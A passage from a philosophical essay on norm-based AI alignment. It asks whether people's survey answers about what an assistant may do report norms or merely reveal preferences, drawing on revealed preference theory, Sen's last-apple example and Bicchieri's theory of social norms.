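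Hausman considers the possibility that economists have a technical concept, which he calls "preference\*", that is defined by choices and unrelated to the everyday word. He replies that economists may define whatever concepts they like, provided they go on to use them, but in practice they use a different one. For example, shares in private prisons rose sharply when Donald Trump won the 2016 election, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing the prisons. Economists explain the rise by citing investors' beliefs about the prisons' future and their preference for higher returns. Choices can't define that preference, because "higher returns" isn't an option investors can choose directly.

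Someone making the measurement objection could also use preference\*. Dana would then certainly have preferred\* "no". But preferences\* are a poor target for alignment, since an assistant built to satisfy them would have handed Romeo the poison. Developers who say they want to satisfy people's preferences presumably mean something better than that, so the objection would no longer be about their view, which is the one norm-based alignment was supposed to collapse into.

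Several philosophers, among them Johanna Thoma, Kate Vredenburgh and Christopher Clarke, have recently tried to revive revealed preference theory. Beck (2024) replies to them in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. He separates the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence from the claim that preferences in economics are patterns of choice. He rejects the second, partly because a pattern of choices can't explain itself. If preferences were patterns of choice, "She chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" would mean that she chose it because she chose it.

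But even if the defenders are right, their position does little to support the measurement objection. As Beck describes it, the position concerns only the word "preference" in economic models. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean it in the ordinary way. The objection depends on a much broader claim, because survey respondents and annotators aren't speaking as economists.

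### Utility functions that fit anything

AI researchers met a version of the same problem when they asked whether advanced systems would pursue goals. If a bored annotator clicks on the left-hand output 500 times without reading any of the outputs, an analyst can write down a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of clicks and 0 to every other. By this function, the annotator has done as well as anyone could. If she had alternated between left and right, or tossed a coin, the analyst could have written another function that fitted just as well.

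The function describes the clicks correctly, but it gives no information about what she wants and doesn't predict her next click. To cover 501 clicks, the analyst has to decide whether to assign the 1 to the sequence that continues with "left" or the one that continues with "right", and both fit everything observed so far.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising utility, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. According to coherence arguments, if an agent doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility, there is another strategy that would do better in at least one situation and worse in none. Some researchers concluded that advanced AI systems would therefore pursue goals. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed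 behavior* (2018), denied that this follows. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, learning that a system maximises one doesn't show that it has a goal. Likewise, learning that Dana's answer maximises some reward function doesn't show that she wants assistants to refuse.

A stronger result about inferring preferences holds even when the analyst rules out functions as artificial as the one for 500 clicks. To infer what someone wants from what she does, the analyst needs an assumption about how her wants lead to actions. The analyst usually assumes that she tends to choose what she wants. But the opposite assumption, that she tends to choose what she wants least, can fit her actions just as well if the analyst also reverses the wants attributed to her. In the formula for reward-rational choice, this means changing the sign of *β* and of every reward. A respondent who values refusal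 2 points above reproducing, with *β* at 1, says "no" 88% of the time, and so does one who values reproducing 2 points above refusal, with *β* at −1.

The second description is absurd, but preferring simpler explanations doesn't exclude it, because it adds only a couple of minus signs to the first. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring simpler models of human decisions can't separate plausible hypotheses from implausible ones that fit the same behaviour, including the hypothesis that people minimise the satisfaction of their own preferences. Analysts exclude that hypothesis because of what they already believe about people.

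The result undermines the idea that choices alone reveal preferences, but it doesn't favour the view that they reveal norms. A respondent who always states the reverse of what she believes would give the same answers as an honest respondent with the opposite beliefs. Anyone who reads "no" as a report of a rule is therefore also assuming that people mostly try to answer truthfully. That assumption seems reasonable for most surveys, but it can't be established from the answers alone.

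### Universal descriptions in physics

One answer to the triviality reply is that a description can apply to everything and still be valuable. For example, a thrown ball, ignoring air resistance, follows the path that minimises a quantity called the action, and physicists can derive the motion of planets and pendulums from a closely related principle.

The comparison is partly fair, and it explains why Jeon and colleagues' framework is useful. But physicists work out the ball's action from its mass and the strength of gravity before they see its path, so the path could prove them wrong. The analyst of the 500 clicks wrote the utility function after seeing the clicks, so nothing the annotator did could have proved it wrong. The choice description helps a robot by a pond because the designer fixed the options and what they stand for in advance, just as physicists do with the action.

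Things that fit the same general description can still differ. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest route between two points, and a ball's motion can also be described as minimising something, but a ball is not a kind of light. Similarly, one formula can cover both a report of a rule and a report of a wish without making the rule a wish.

Grace (2021) makes a related argument against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She holds that coherence arguments do imply a pressure on AI systems to become goal-directed, that is, to consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. If so, the fact that every behaviour fits some utility function doesn't settle how systems will develop. But her conclusion depends on that pressure existing, which is a claim about how systems change. The measurement objection would need a comparable claim about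 people, for example that their reports of rules tend to shift towards what they want. That may well be true to some extent, but calling every answer a choice doesn't establish it.

### Facts have an outside check

The most serious challenge to the parity argument is that factual reports have an outside check which reports of norms may lack. If the technician's entry looks wrong, someone can put a second thermometer in the freezer. Someone who doubts the label "dog" can find the animal. New evidence can show that even a verdict was mistaken. But if Dana says that a shared standard forbids reproducing stories, no instrument can measure that standard, and the obvious check, asking other people, produces more answers.

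The contrast is less sharp than it looks. A second technician who checks the freezer also chooses what to write down, so if choosing made a report unreliable, the check wouldn't help. There is also evidence of norms outside survey answers, since people write rules down and complain when others break them. These acts are choices too, but that shows only how widely the word "choice" applies.

More importantly, a report is still a report even if nobody can check it. Suppose the technician's freezer has since been scrapped and no other record survives. Nobody can now find out whether it was at −12 °C that morning. Her entry is harder to trust, but it hasn't become a statement of what she wanted. If Dana's answer is equally hard to check, a developer has reason to be cautious about it, but not to treat it as a wish.

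The parity does fail in some cases. If ten housemates meet to decide when the house should be quiet, there is no rule yet for anyone to report. When one of them says "nobody should play music after eleven", she is helping to make the rule, and she may be contributing only her own preference. Once the housemates have agreed, any of them can report the rule, even one who voted for midnight. Some of the standards that proponents of norm-based alignment want people to negotiate will also start with no rule to report.

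A defender might go further and say that a rule like this consists only of preferences, because it exists only while enough housemates want it. Someone who reports the rule would then be reporting a fact about preferences. But those preferences are the group's, not her own, so her answer still wouldn't reveal what she wants. The defender's claim is also about what norms consist of, and it would need its own support, since "we can learn about norms only by asking" doesn't imply it.

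### Wishes that colour the answers

The triviality reply does not weaken at all the practical objection that answers about norms may be as unreliable as answers about preferences. The parity argument may even make the problem look worse, because factual reports are often unreliable in ways related to what people want. A tired technician who dreads calling the engineer might write down −12.4 as −13, or glance at the display and see what she hoped to see.

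Suppose that in a borderline trial, 40% of the jurors who hope for an acquittal vote "not guilty", compared with 20% of those who don't. A "not guilty" vote is then 2-to-1 evidence that the juror hoped for an acquittal. The vote is still a judgement about the case, though a partly wishful one. A legal researcher who compared the votes with later evidence might detect the bias and correct for it.

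For question B this correction is harder. A developer can ask the same people what they would like and what the rule is, and may well find that the answers correlate, but that wouldn't show why. People who want the stories may persuade themselves that the rule permits them, or people who believe in the rule may come to want what it requires. With a freezer, a second thermometer would help settle the matter. Developers who rely on reports of norms need a substitute for that thermometer, and the triviality reply doesn't suggest one.

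The reply shows that we can't infer from "this answer is a choice" either that the answer is only a preference or that it is more than one. "I would enjoy it" is also a choice of answer, and it reports what someone likes. "You may not put pineapple on a pizza" quite possibly does too, although it has the grammar of a rule, since most people who say this are telling us about their taste in pizza. The parity argument gives no way to tell whether "An assistant may not reproduce copyrighted stories" is more like the remark about pineapple or the entry in the freezer log, because all three are choices.

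## When the choice description can be tested

A defender of the measurement objection can make a more demanding claim that doesn't rely on the word "choice". The defender specifies the options before looking at any answers, then claims that a respondent's answers across several sets of options all fit one fixed ranking. Economists call such answers rationalisable. People's answers about norms could fit no such ranking, so this claim could turn out to be false.

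### Counting the patterns

Suppose a household robot fetches fruit for its owner from a bowl that everyone in the house shares. A developer fixes three options for what the robot brings: nothing, the red apple or the green apple. The developer then asks a respondent what the robot should bring when the available options (the menu) are:

- nothing or the red apple
- nothing or the green apple
- the red apple or the green apple, because the owner insists on having fruit
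- any of the three

The first three questions have two possible answers each and the last has three, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of answers. A strict ranking, one without ties, determines all four answers, because the respondent always names the highest-ranked option available. Three options have only six strict rankings, and each produces a different pattern, so the restricted claim excludes the other 18. In six of these, the answers about pairs form a cycle, for example when the respondent chooses red over green, green over nothing, and nothing over red. In the other 12, the answers about pairs form a ranking, but the answer about all three options contradicts it.

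Question B, about copyrighted stories, has only two patterns, "yes" and "no", and each fits a ranking. So a single yes-or-no question can't test the restricted claim, no matter how many people answer it. Even the fruit bowl is a fairly weak test of one person, because someone answering at random would pass a quarter of the time.

The usual way to state the test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks *x* when *y* is available, she must never pick *y* when *x* is available. Writing *c(S)* for the option she picks from menu *S*, and *T* for any other menu, the axiom is

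$$\text{if } c(S) = x,\; y \in S \text{ and } y \neq x,\; \text{ then } c(T) \neq y \text{ whenever } x \in T.$$

Applied to all four menus, the axiom excludes the same 18 patterns.

### The last apple

Good manners can lead someone to violate the weak axiom. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without considering something outside it, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In his example, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the basket and politely takes nothing, but she would have taken one if there had been two.

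The guest takes nothing when only one apple is left, but takes that same apple when there are others, even though she could still take nothing. Although this violates the axiom, her behaviour is coherent, because she would like an apple and thinks it rude to take the last one.

A respondent with the same manners might tell the developer that the robot should bring nothing if only the red apple is left, but should bring the red apple if both apples are there. No ranking of the developer's three options fits both answers, so the restricted claim is false for this respondent.

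The defender can repair it by re-describing the options. "The red apple" becomes two options, "the last apple" and "an apple when another remains". The guest's choices now fit a single ranking, in which "an apple when another remains" comes first, "nothing" second and "the last apple" third. The conflict disappears because "nothing" is the only option that still appears on both menus.

Breaking the axiom isn't a sure sign of a norm, either. Sen also imagines a man whom a distant acquaintance invites to tea. He would accept, but if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home. Adding cocaine to the menu changes his choice between tea and staying at home, which again violates the axiom. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the change by what he learns from the menu. Once cocaine is offered, he knows that accepting would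 mean having tea in a house where people use cocaine, not the ordinary afternoon it might have been. He likes that less than staying at home, so he can decline without any change in his wishes.

### Which re-descriptions are legitimate

The repair for the last apple seems reasonable, but an analyst could repair any inconsistency this way. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) describes Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle, but splitting "home" into "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" turns them into a ranking.

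*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) adds the example of an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. His preferences look foolish, but they too form a ranking if we split "Fiat" into "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen".

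In the fruit bowl example, an analyst could label every option with the menu it came from. The three options would become nine, each on only one menu. All 24 patterns would then fit some ranking, so the unrestricted claim, which allows such labels, excludes none of them.

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. As Filipović explains, Broome ties this to whether the difference makes an outcome better or worse. Cowardice arguably makes an outcome worse, so Maurice can count "home" as two outcomes. But Volkswagen's presence on the list doesn't affect what Fiat shares will earn, so Herb can't do the same with "Fiat". "The last apple" presumably passes this test, since taking it leaves nothing for anybody else.

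This remedy weakens the measurement objection. To decide that "the last apple" is a legitimate option, the analyst has to recognise that taking it is inconsiderate. The analyst therefore relies on something very close to the norm to describe the options, before inferring any preference from the answers. A defender who accepts Broome's rule can hardly add that the norm was only a preference that the answers revealed.

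Filipović doubts that Broome's rule can settle harder cases. In one variation, Maurice knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to visit real ones. To decide whether feeling silly counts, the analyst has to know whether it makes the outcome worse. That depends on whether Maurice can reasonably treat the two ways of staying at home as different, which is the question the rule was meant to answer.

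James Dreier proposed asking the person instead. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes his proposal as counting Maurice rational if he cares which alternative he turned down, and irrational if he hadn't noticed that his preferences run in a circle or didn't mind. Developers could easily do the same by asking a respondent whether it matters that the apple is the last one. But the test seems too lenient, because Herb does care that Volkswagen is on the list. Mamou also objects that the test requires people to compare options that could never appear together, such as mountaineering and "home instead of Rome".

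### A ranking with some options banned

Bossert and Suzumura leave the options unchanged and add the norm separately. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the norm forbids people to pick from it. For Sen's guest, the list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is "nothing or one apple". The option a person picks must then rank at least as high as every other option the norm permits on that menu. If the list is empty, this is the ordinary theory of revealed preference.

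On this account, the guest ranks an apple above nothing whether there is one apple or two, but when there is only one, the norm forbids her to act on that ranking. Under re-description, she ranks the last apple below nothing, as though she would rather go without. Both accounts fit all her choices. The measurement objection depends on the re-described version, but her choices alone give no reason to prefer it.

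The norm-based account can be just as empty. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of bans that leaves at least one option on each menu, so an analyst could fit any of the 24 patterns by waiting for the answers and then banning every option the respondent didn't pick. Some of the norms that fit are also absurd. For example, Sen's guest might dislike apples but obey a rule that everyone must take one when there are two in the basket. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, therefore works out which choices only one norm could explain.

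The norm-based account becomes testable if the analyst fixes the norm in advance. If the norm is, for example, that the robot must never bring the last apple, the answers to the first two questions must be "nothing". That leaves six patterns, four of which fit a ranking of the permitted options.

| Claim about the fruit-bowl answers | Patterns it allows | Patterns it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking of three options fixed in advance | 6 | 18 |
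| One ranking of options re-described afterwards | 24 | 0 |
| One ranking plus the last-apple rule, fixed in advance | 4 | 20 |
| One ranking plus any bans chosen afterwards | 24 | 0 |

Explaining answers by norms rather than preferences does not make an account more or less testable. With either, an analyst can adjust the details to fit the answers after seeing them, and can avoid this by fixing the details beforehand.

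### Moral theories restated as maximisation

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it brings about the most good. Some hold that any plausible moral theory can be restated in this form, even one built on strict prohibitions.

Suppose a theory forbids Ann to lie, even when her lie would stop two other people from lying. A rule to minimize the number of lies would require her to lie. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the description of an outcome can include who lied to bring it about. A philosopher can then rank outcomes for Ann so that her own lying is worse than lying by two other people. Under that ranking, Ann does best by telling the truth, as the prohibition requires.

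The restatement may be useful, for instance for working out what Ann should do when she isn't sure whether a statement is true. But the philosopher had to consult the prohibition first to write the ranking. It would be strange to conclude that the theory was always about producing good outcomes, just as it would be to conclude that Sen's guest never wanted the apple.

A restriction also gives content to the claim that every moral theory maximises the good. If everyone must use the same ranking of outcomes, and outcomes with fewer lies must always rank higher, Ann should lie. The theory that forbids her to lie then doesn't maximise the good, so the claim is false. Without such restrictions, the claim may be true of nearly every theory, but then it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

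### Testing generosity

Economists have run the restricted test on behaviour that looks guided by norms. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student. Each student made eight decisions, or 11 in the last of the five sessions, and the value of the tokens varied. In one decision, a student had 60 tokens, worth one point each if she kept them and two points each if she passed them on. Each point was worth 10 cents, so keeping everything would earn her $6, while passing on 20 tokens would give both students $4. The experimenters paid out one decision, picked at random.

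The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), unlike the weak axiom, covers chains of choices, which matters when people don't face every possible menu. In a dessert example that Mamou takes from Sen, a guest picks a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. Each pair is offered only once, so her choices don't break the weak axiom, but they fit no ranking. GARP detects such cycles while allowing for ties.

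Eighteen of the 176 students broke at least one of the axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked. Most of these violations would have disappeared with a tiny change to one choice, and only three students (1.7%) departed seriously from a stable ranking. The test wasn't easy to pass by luck. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 students who divided their tokens at random, 78% failed with eight decisions and 95% with 11.

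The rankings varied widely. Forty students kept everything, 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, and 25 always divided the money equally, as someone following a norm of equal shares would. The choices of these 25 fit a stable ranking exactly, because they always maximised the smaller of the two payments.

Those 25 may have been following a norm or may simply have liked equal outcomes. Their choices are the same either way, so passing the test doesn't show that norms are absent. People seem to have passed more easily when choosing how much to give than when choosing what to consume. Andreoni and Miller report an earlier experiment by Reinhard Sippel, in which people chose among eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games, and 95% of them violated GARP. His experiment differed in several ways, so the two failure rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, it would be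 unreasonable to conclude that people have preferences about giving but not about soft drinks.

Factual answers can also pass. If the hospital technician had to name the coldest freezer on each of four menus, made from three freezers in the same way as the fruit bowl menus, careful answers would fit a single ranking by temperature. A pass shows that the answers follow some ranking, but not what the ranking is based on.

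Andreoni and Miller studied how people divided money, and answers about what an AI system may do could follow a different pattern. Their students made all their decisions in one setting. When each token was worth the same to both people, the students gave away about 23% of their tokens on average. Two other experiments, with stricter anonymity, found averages of 9% and 15%. A ranking of payments that is stable in one setting may therefore change in another. A defender of the choice description could keep the ranking stable by including the degree of anonymity in each option, but that would be re-describing the options again.

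### Is there a middle course?

The reduction of norms to preferences is informative only if analysts fix the options in advance. Developers then have to check it against data, and anyone who follows the same manners as Sen's guest is a counterexample. If analysts may re-describe the options however they like, the reduction is true of every possible set of answers, so developers can't learn anything from it about any of them.

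One response is to accept that the choice description is empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers treat the theory of rational choice as a way of organising what we know about a person's desires and beliefs, rather than as a standard she could fail to meet. This use is sensible, but norms and preferences can be described in the same way and still be different things.

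Filipović suggests giving up the idea that one standard of consistency applies everywhere. Transitive preferences might be required of someone like Herb, who is investing for profit, but not of a guest at dinner. A defender who accepted this would have to show that questions about norms are subject to the same requirement as investments, and the example of the last apple suggests that at least some of them aren't.

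A more promising compromise would let analysts re-describe options after seeing some answers, provided the new description predicts further answers. If "the last apple" explains a respondent's answers about apples, she should also say that the robot must leave the last pear and the last slice of bread. Herb's feelings about Fiat and Volkswagen would probably not predict his choices among other shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the related idea of choosing the description that best balances simplicity against fit with the person's other preferences.

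Developers could test this version of the claim with ordinary surveys, and it is not obviously false. But it is too weak to establish the measurement objection. If the prediction about pears and bread succeeds, the developer has found that the respondent's answers depend on whether somebody would be taking the last of something shared, which is the content of a norm about sharing. The respondent's answers would fit the same ranking whether she wants the robot to follow that norm or thinks it is silly etiquette that the robot is still bound by.

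## Whether norm answers depend on what others expect

A respondent who says the robot must leave the last apple may want it to, or may only know that the household expects it. A developer could try to find out which by telling her that nobody in the house minds about last apples any more. This gives her a reason to change her answer if she was reporting a house rule, but may make no difference if she was saying what she wants.

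This test assumes that norms depend on what people believe about one another. Bicchieri includes that dependence in her definition of a social norm in *The Grammar of Society* (2006).

### Bicchieri's definition

The definition applies to situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating, such as neighbours sharing a well. A rule for such a situation is a social norm in a group if enough members meet two conditions:

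1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this kind.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided they believe (a) that enough of the group follows it and (b) that enough of the group expects them to follow it.

Belief (a) is an empirical expectation and belief (b) is a normative expectation. In the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri adds a variant of (b) for people who follow the rule only if they also believe that others want them to and might reward or punish them.

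The first condition refers to situations because few norms apply everywhere. A rule about returning favours may not apply if the favour was a bribe. "Enough" has no fixed value, since one neighbour might follow a rule when half the others do and another only when nearly all do.

A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one should do, which may differ from one's own view. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil and don't think anyone ought to, but wear one because they believe the people around them think they should. If none of them says she dislikes it, each may take the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction. The norm can then survive even though most of the women who follow it dislike it.

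Because the preference is conditional, a norm can also exist even if nobody follows it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. An observer who recorded only their behavior might conclude that they preferred to work at night.

### Coats, favours and killing

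Bicchieri distinguishes a norm from a custom or a personal moral conviction by asking what someone would do if their beliefs about other people changed. She would go on brushing her teeth if everyone else stopped, because she finds it hygienic and likes mint toothpaste. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but they would wear them even if others didn't. But someone who always tells the truth might imagine a world of habitual liars and realise that he would start lying too.

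This table applies two such questions to four practices.

| Practice | If others stopped | If others carried on but no longer thought one ought to |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a coat in winter | Carries on | Carries on |
| Driving on the right | Stops | Carries on |
| Returning favours, as a social norm | Stops | Stops |
| Not killing, as a moral conviction | Carries on | Carries on |

The two questions can identify a social norm, but they can't distinguish a moral conviction from a preference for wearing a coat to keep warm, because both produce the same answers. Bicchieri distinguishes them by the person's attitude, since a moral norm demands commitment whatever others do.

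Researchers can put questions like these in a survey. *Determinants of hand hygiene compliance among nurses in US hospitals* adapts Bicchieri's questions to find out what nurses consider proper, what they expect their colleagues to do, and what they believe others expect of them. Software that infers norms from how often people do something does so without such questions. *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, a review of these methods, warns that they can mistake personal norms for shared ones in small groups.

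### Changing what people believe about others

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested how expectations affect conduct in the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides some money with another who has no say. The experimenters shifted dictators' expectations towards either fairness or selfishness. When what dictators expected others to do conflicted with what they expected others to think right, their expectations about other dictators' choices significantly predicted how they divided the money, but their expectations about what others thought right did not once the analysis controlled for the former.

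This result casts some doubt on whether sensitivity to approval can identify norms. But the experiment measured what people did with money, not what they said one ought to do. A dictator who thinks that everyone approves of sharing but nobody shares might keep the money and still say, if asked, that one ought to share.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested a much more artificial rule on about 14,000 people, most of them online workers in the United States. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with $1 and lost 5 cents every second. The instructions said, "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green." Waiting took 12 seconds and cost more than half the money, while jumping the light hurt nobody and brought no penalty. In the main experiment, 70% waited. Among those who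 first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, 58% waited.

Even this pointless rule created social expectations. Nearly 80% of observers thought most people would find waiting very socially appropriate, and the median observer guessed that 60% of participants would wait.

Gächter and colleagues tested whether such beliefs mattered by asking new participants what they would do in each of five scenarios. For one group, the scenarios varied the share of other people who disapproved of jumping the light. As that share rose from under 20% to over 80%, the proportion who said they would wait rose from 35% to 56%. For another group, the scenarios varied how many other people waited, and the proportion who said they would wait rose from about 28% to 56% as more others did.

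These averages conceal large differences between individuals.

| Choices across the five scenarios | Varying how many disapprove (158 people) | Varying how many wait (159 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 19% | 20% |
| Never waits | 29% | 34% |
| Waits once enough others disapprove or wait | 30% | 31% |
| Follows no steady pattern | 22% | 15% |

About a fifth of each group waited in all five scenarios. Someone answering at random would do so about 3% of the time. After adding a later replication, Gächter and colleagues put the figure at about 23% and treat it as a lower bound on the share of people who respect the rule for its own sake.

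It might also be too high. No participant saw both kinds of scenario, so someone who waited no matter how few people disapproved may have assumed that most people would wait. The stakes were small, and some participants may have wanted to obey the experimenter, who set the rule. The task also doesn't involve a social norm by Bicchieri's definition, since no one else's interests are at stake. Still, it's hard to explain all of the waiting by beliefs about other people.

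Unconditional waiting became more common when breaking the rule did harm. In a later version, jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and the proportion who waited in every scenario rose from about 27% to 39%, as one would expect if some people follow rules for moral reasons. It rose further, to 57%, when rule-breakers also faced a 90% chance of losing their earnings. Someone who fears a fine has a reason to wait whatever other people do or think, so a person who ignores social expectations isn't necessarily acting on a moral conviction.

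A smaller experiment, with 490 people, comes closer to measuring norm answers because participants gave judgements about the rule. Those who had seen others jump the light judged waiting just as socially appropriate as before, but judged jumping less inappropriate. Learning what others do can therefore change what people say about a norm, which makes the two kinds of expectation hard to manipulate separately. A developer who tells respondents that everyone copies stories may also make them think that everyone approves.

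### Conditions that annotators name themselves

A developer can ask people directly what a norm depends on, instead of changing their beliefs. In *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave annotators a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office. The annotators named circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, spitting is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient who is still checking in.

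The collection contains about 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each. Conditions sometimes combine in surprising ways. It is usually okay for a waiter to drink soda, and usually okay to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. A developer who recorded only "drinking soda is okay" would miss this exception.

These data show that norms depend on circumstances, but so do preferences, since most people want a coat only when it's cold. Bicchieri's test would require conditions about what people believe, such as "when customers don't think the waiter ought to stop". NormBank's conditions mainly describe the situation, including people's roles and ages, the country and the time of day.

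Its labels also blur Bicchieri's distinction, because "expected" covers both behaviour that duty requires and behaviour that is merely very likely. At a dentist's office, paying the bill is both required and very likely, while looking nervous is only very likely. A developer would have to split the label before using it to teach an assistant what it ought to do.

By majority vote, outside evaluators rated only about half of the annotations they checked as fully correct. Ziems and colleagues trace some disagreements to what annotators knew. One annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who didn't know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. The two seem to differ much more in knowledge than in taste, since learning about the tradition would presumably change the second annotator's answer without changing what they want.

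### Telling respondents that others accept copying

Seven of the ten people who answered questions A and B said that an assistant may not reproduce copyrighted stories. Suppose the developer later tells all ten that most authors and readers now accept assistants that do this.

Dana, who wanted the stories but said "no", based her answer on the standard that binds assistants now. If she thinks of that standard as a social norm, the news removes her reason for saying "no", and she switches to "yes" even though she wants the stories just as she did before. But if she thinks of it as copyright law, she may keep her answer, since the law doesn't change when attitudes relax. Bicchieri's definition covers only informal norms, so the developer would have to ask Dana which kind of standard she had in mind.

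Paul, another invented respondent, said "no" because he would like assistants to write something original. The news gives him no reason to switch. Ines said "no" because she thinks it's wrong to copy people's work without their consent, whatever anyone else thinks. She wouldn't switch if she heard only that readers accept copying, but she might if she heard that authors do, because she could take their acceptance as consent. Her moral principle would be the same, and only the facts would have changed. The developer should therefore tell some respondents about readers and others about authors.

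The news could also change what people want. Someone who wanted assistants to refuse out of sympathy for authors might stop wanting that after hearing that authors don't mind. To check for this, the developer can ask respondents, before and after the news, whether they would prefer on balance that assistants reproduced the stories. Suppose four of the seven switch to "yes" on question B, but only one of the ten changes her answer about what she would prefer. Then at least three people changed their answer about the norm without reporting a change in what they want.

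The developer also has to decide whose acceptance to mention. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* explains that social expectations concern a "reference network", the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the person deciding. A father arranging his daughter's marriage may care what his neighbours think but not what people in distant villages think. An assistant with users in many countries has no obvious reference network.

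Another difference is that Bicchieri's definition is about people deciding whether to follow a rule themselves, while question B is about what an assistant may do. Dana isn't deciding whether to comply, so the developer can test only her answer. This makes the dictator experiment less worrying for norm-based alignment, because what others do may influence respondents less when they have no money to keep.

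### Preferences that depend on other people

A defender of the measurement objection can point out that Bicchieri defines norms in terms of preferences and even writes them as rankings. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4, so a selfish player most wants to be the only one who doesn't cooperate. In Bicchieri's account, someone following a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual non-cooperation second, being the only one who doesn't cooperate third, and being the only one who does last.

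An analyst can write the condition into the option, as when an apple is described as "the last apple", and get a fixed ranking of "sharing when others expect it" and its alternatives. This is a serious objection to the claim that norms fall outside the theory of preference just because they depend on what others expect.

However, the preferences in the definition belong to the people who follow the norm. Someone can report the norm without sharing those preferences, as with the housemates' rule about music. Turnbull could report that the Ik had a norm of returning favours even if he had no preference, conditional or otherwise, for following it himself.

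Bicchieri also considers the objection that distinguishing motives is pointless when the behaviour is the same. She replies with an experiment in which a kind person and a norm follower may both cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate. They are then told that the other player will do the opposite of whatever they do, so they must either exploit or be exploited. If they would lose little by being exploited, the kind person should prefer it, while a norm follower who isn't also kind has no reason to. The experiment separates the two motives by how people with each motive rank the outcomes, so it doesn't show that either motive is something other than a preference.

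An answer that changes with news about other people isn't necessarily about a norm. Someone may want wide trousers only while other people wear them, or choose a messaging app only because her friends use it. Bicchieri accepts that fashions and conventions, like norms, rest on conditional preferences. Formal models of preference can include this dependence. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, note that some economic theories of social preferences already describe players who act fairly if they believe others will. In the simulation that Tomašev and colleagues built, each user's values drift towards the average of their nearest neighbours' values in a social network, with no separate variable for what anybody thinks they ought to do.

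The trouser wearer doesn't usually believe that others would think she was failing in a duty if she wore narrow trousers. An answer that depends on what others think one *ought* to do is therefore better evidence of a norm than one that depends on what they do or like. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a conformist might want assistants to do whatever society thinks they should. His answer to question B and his stated preference would then change together, and the developer couldn't tell which change caused the other.

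### Convictions that do not move

An answer can be about a norm without depending on what others expect. Ines's principle about consent doesn't depend on others' expectations, but it would be odd to call it a mere preference for that reason. Most people who think it wrong to help poison a neighbour would presumably say so even if they heard that everyone else approved. Bicchieri's definition doesn't count such convictions as social norms, but norm-based alignment can hardly work without them.

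Bicchieri doubts that even moral convictions are completely unconditional. She suggests that someone living where murder was routine might resist at first, then join in, and eventually come to see it as justified. But she is describing a slow change under extreme conditions, and telling survey respondents what the majority thinks is unlikely to have the same effect.

Whether an answer changes with what others expect is best treated as evidence of whether it reports a norm, and a change is stronger evidence than no change. Suppose that 60% of people reporting a social norm would switch their answer after hearing that readers accept copying, compared with 10% of people expressing a wish. A switch then favours "report" over "wish" by 6 to 1, while no switch favours "wish" by only 2.25 to 1. The absence of a switch also doesn't distinguish Paul, who has a wish, from Ines, who has a principle.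 A developer who discarded every answer that didn't change would therefore lose principles such as the rule against helping poisoners, and keep only conventions such as the etiquette about last apples.

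## What would have to change for the answer to change

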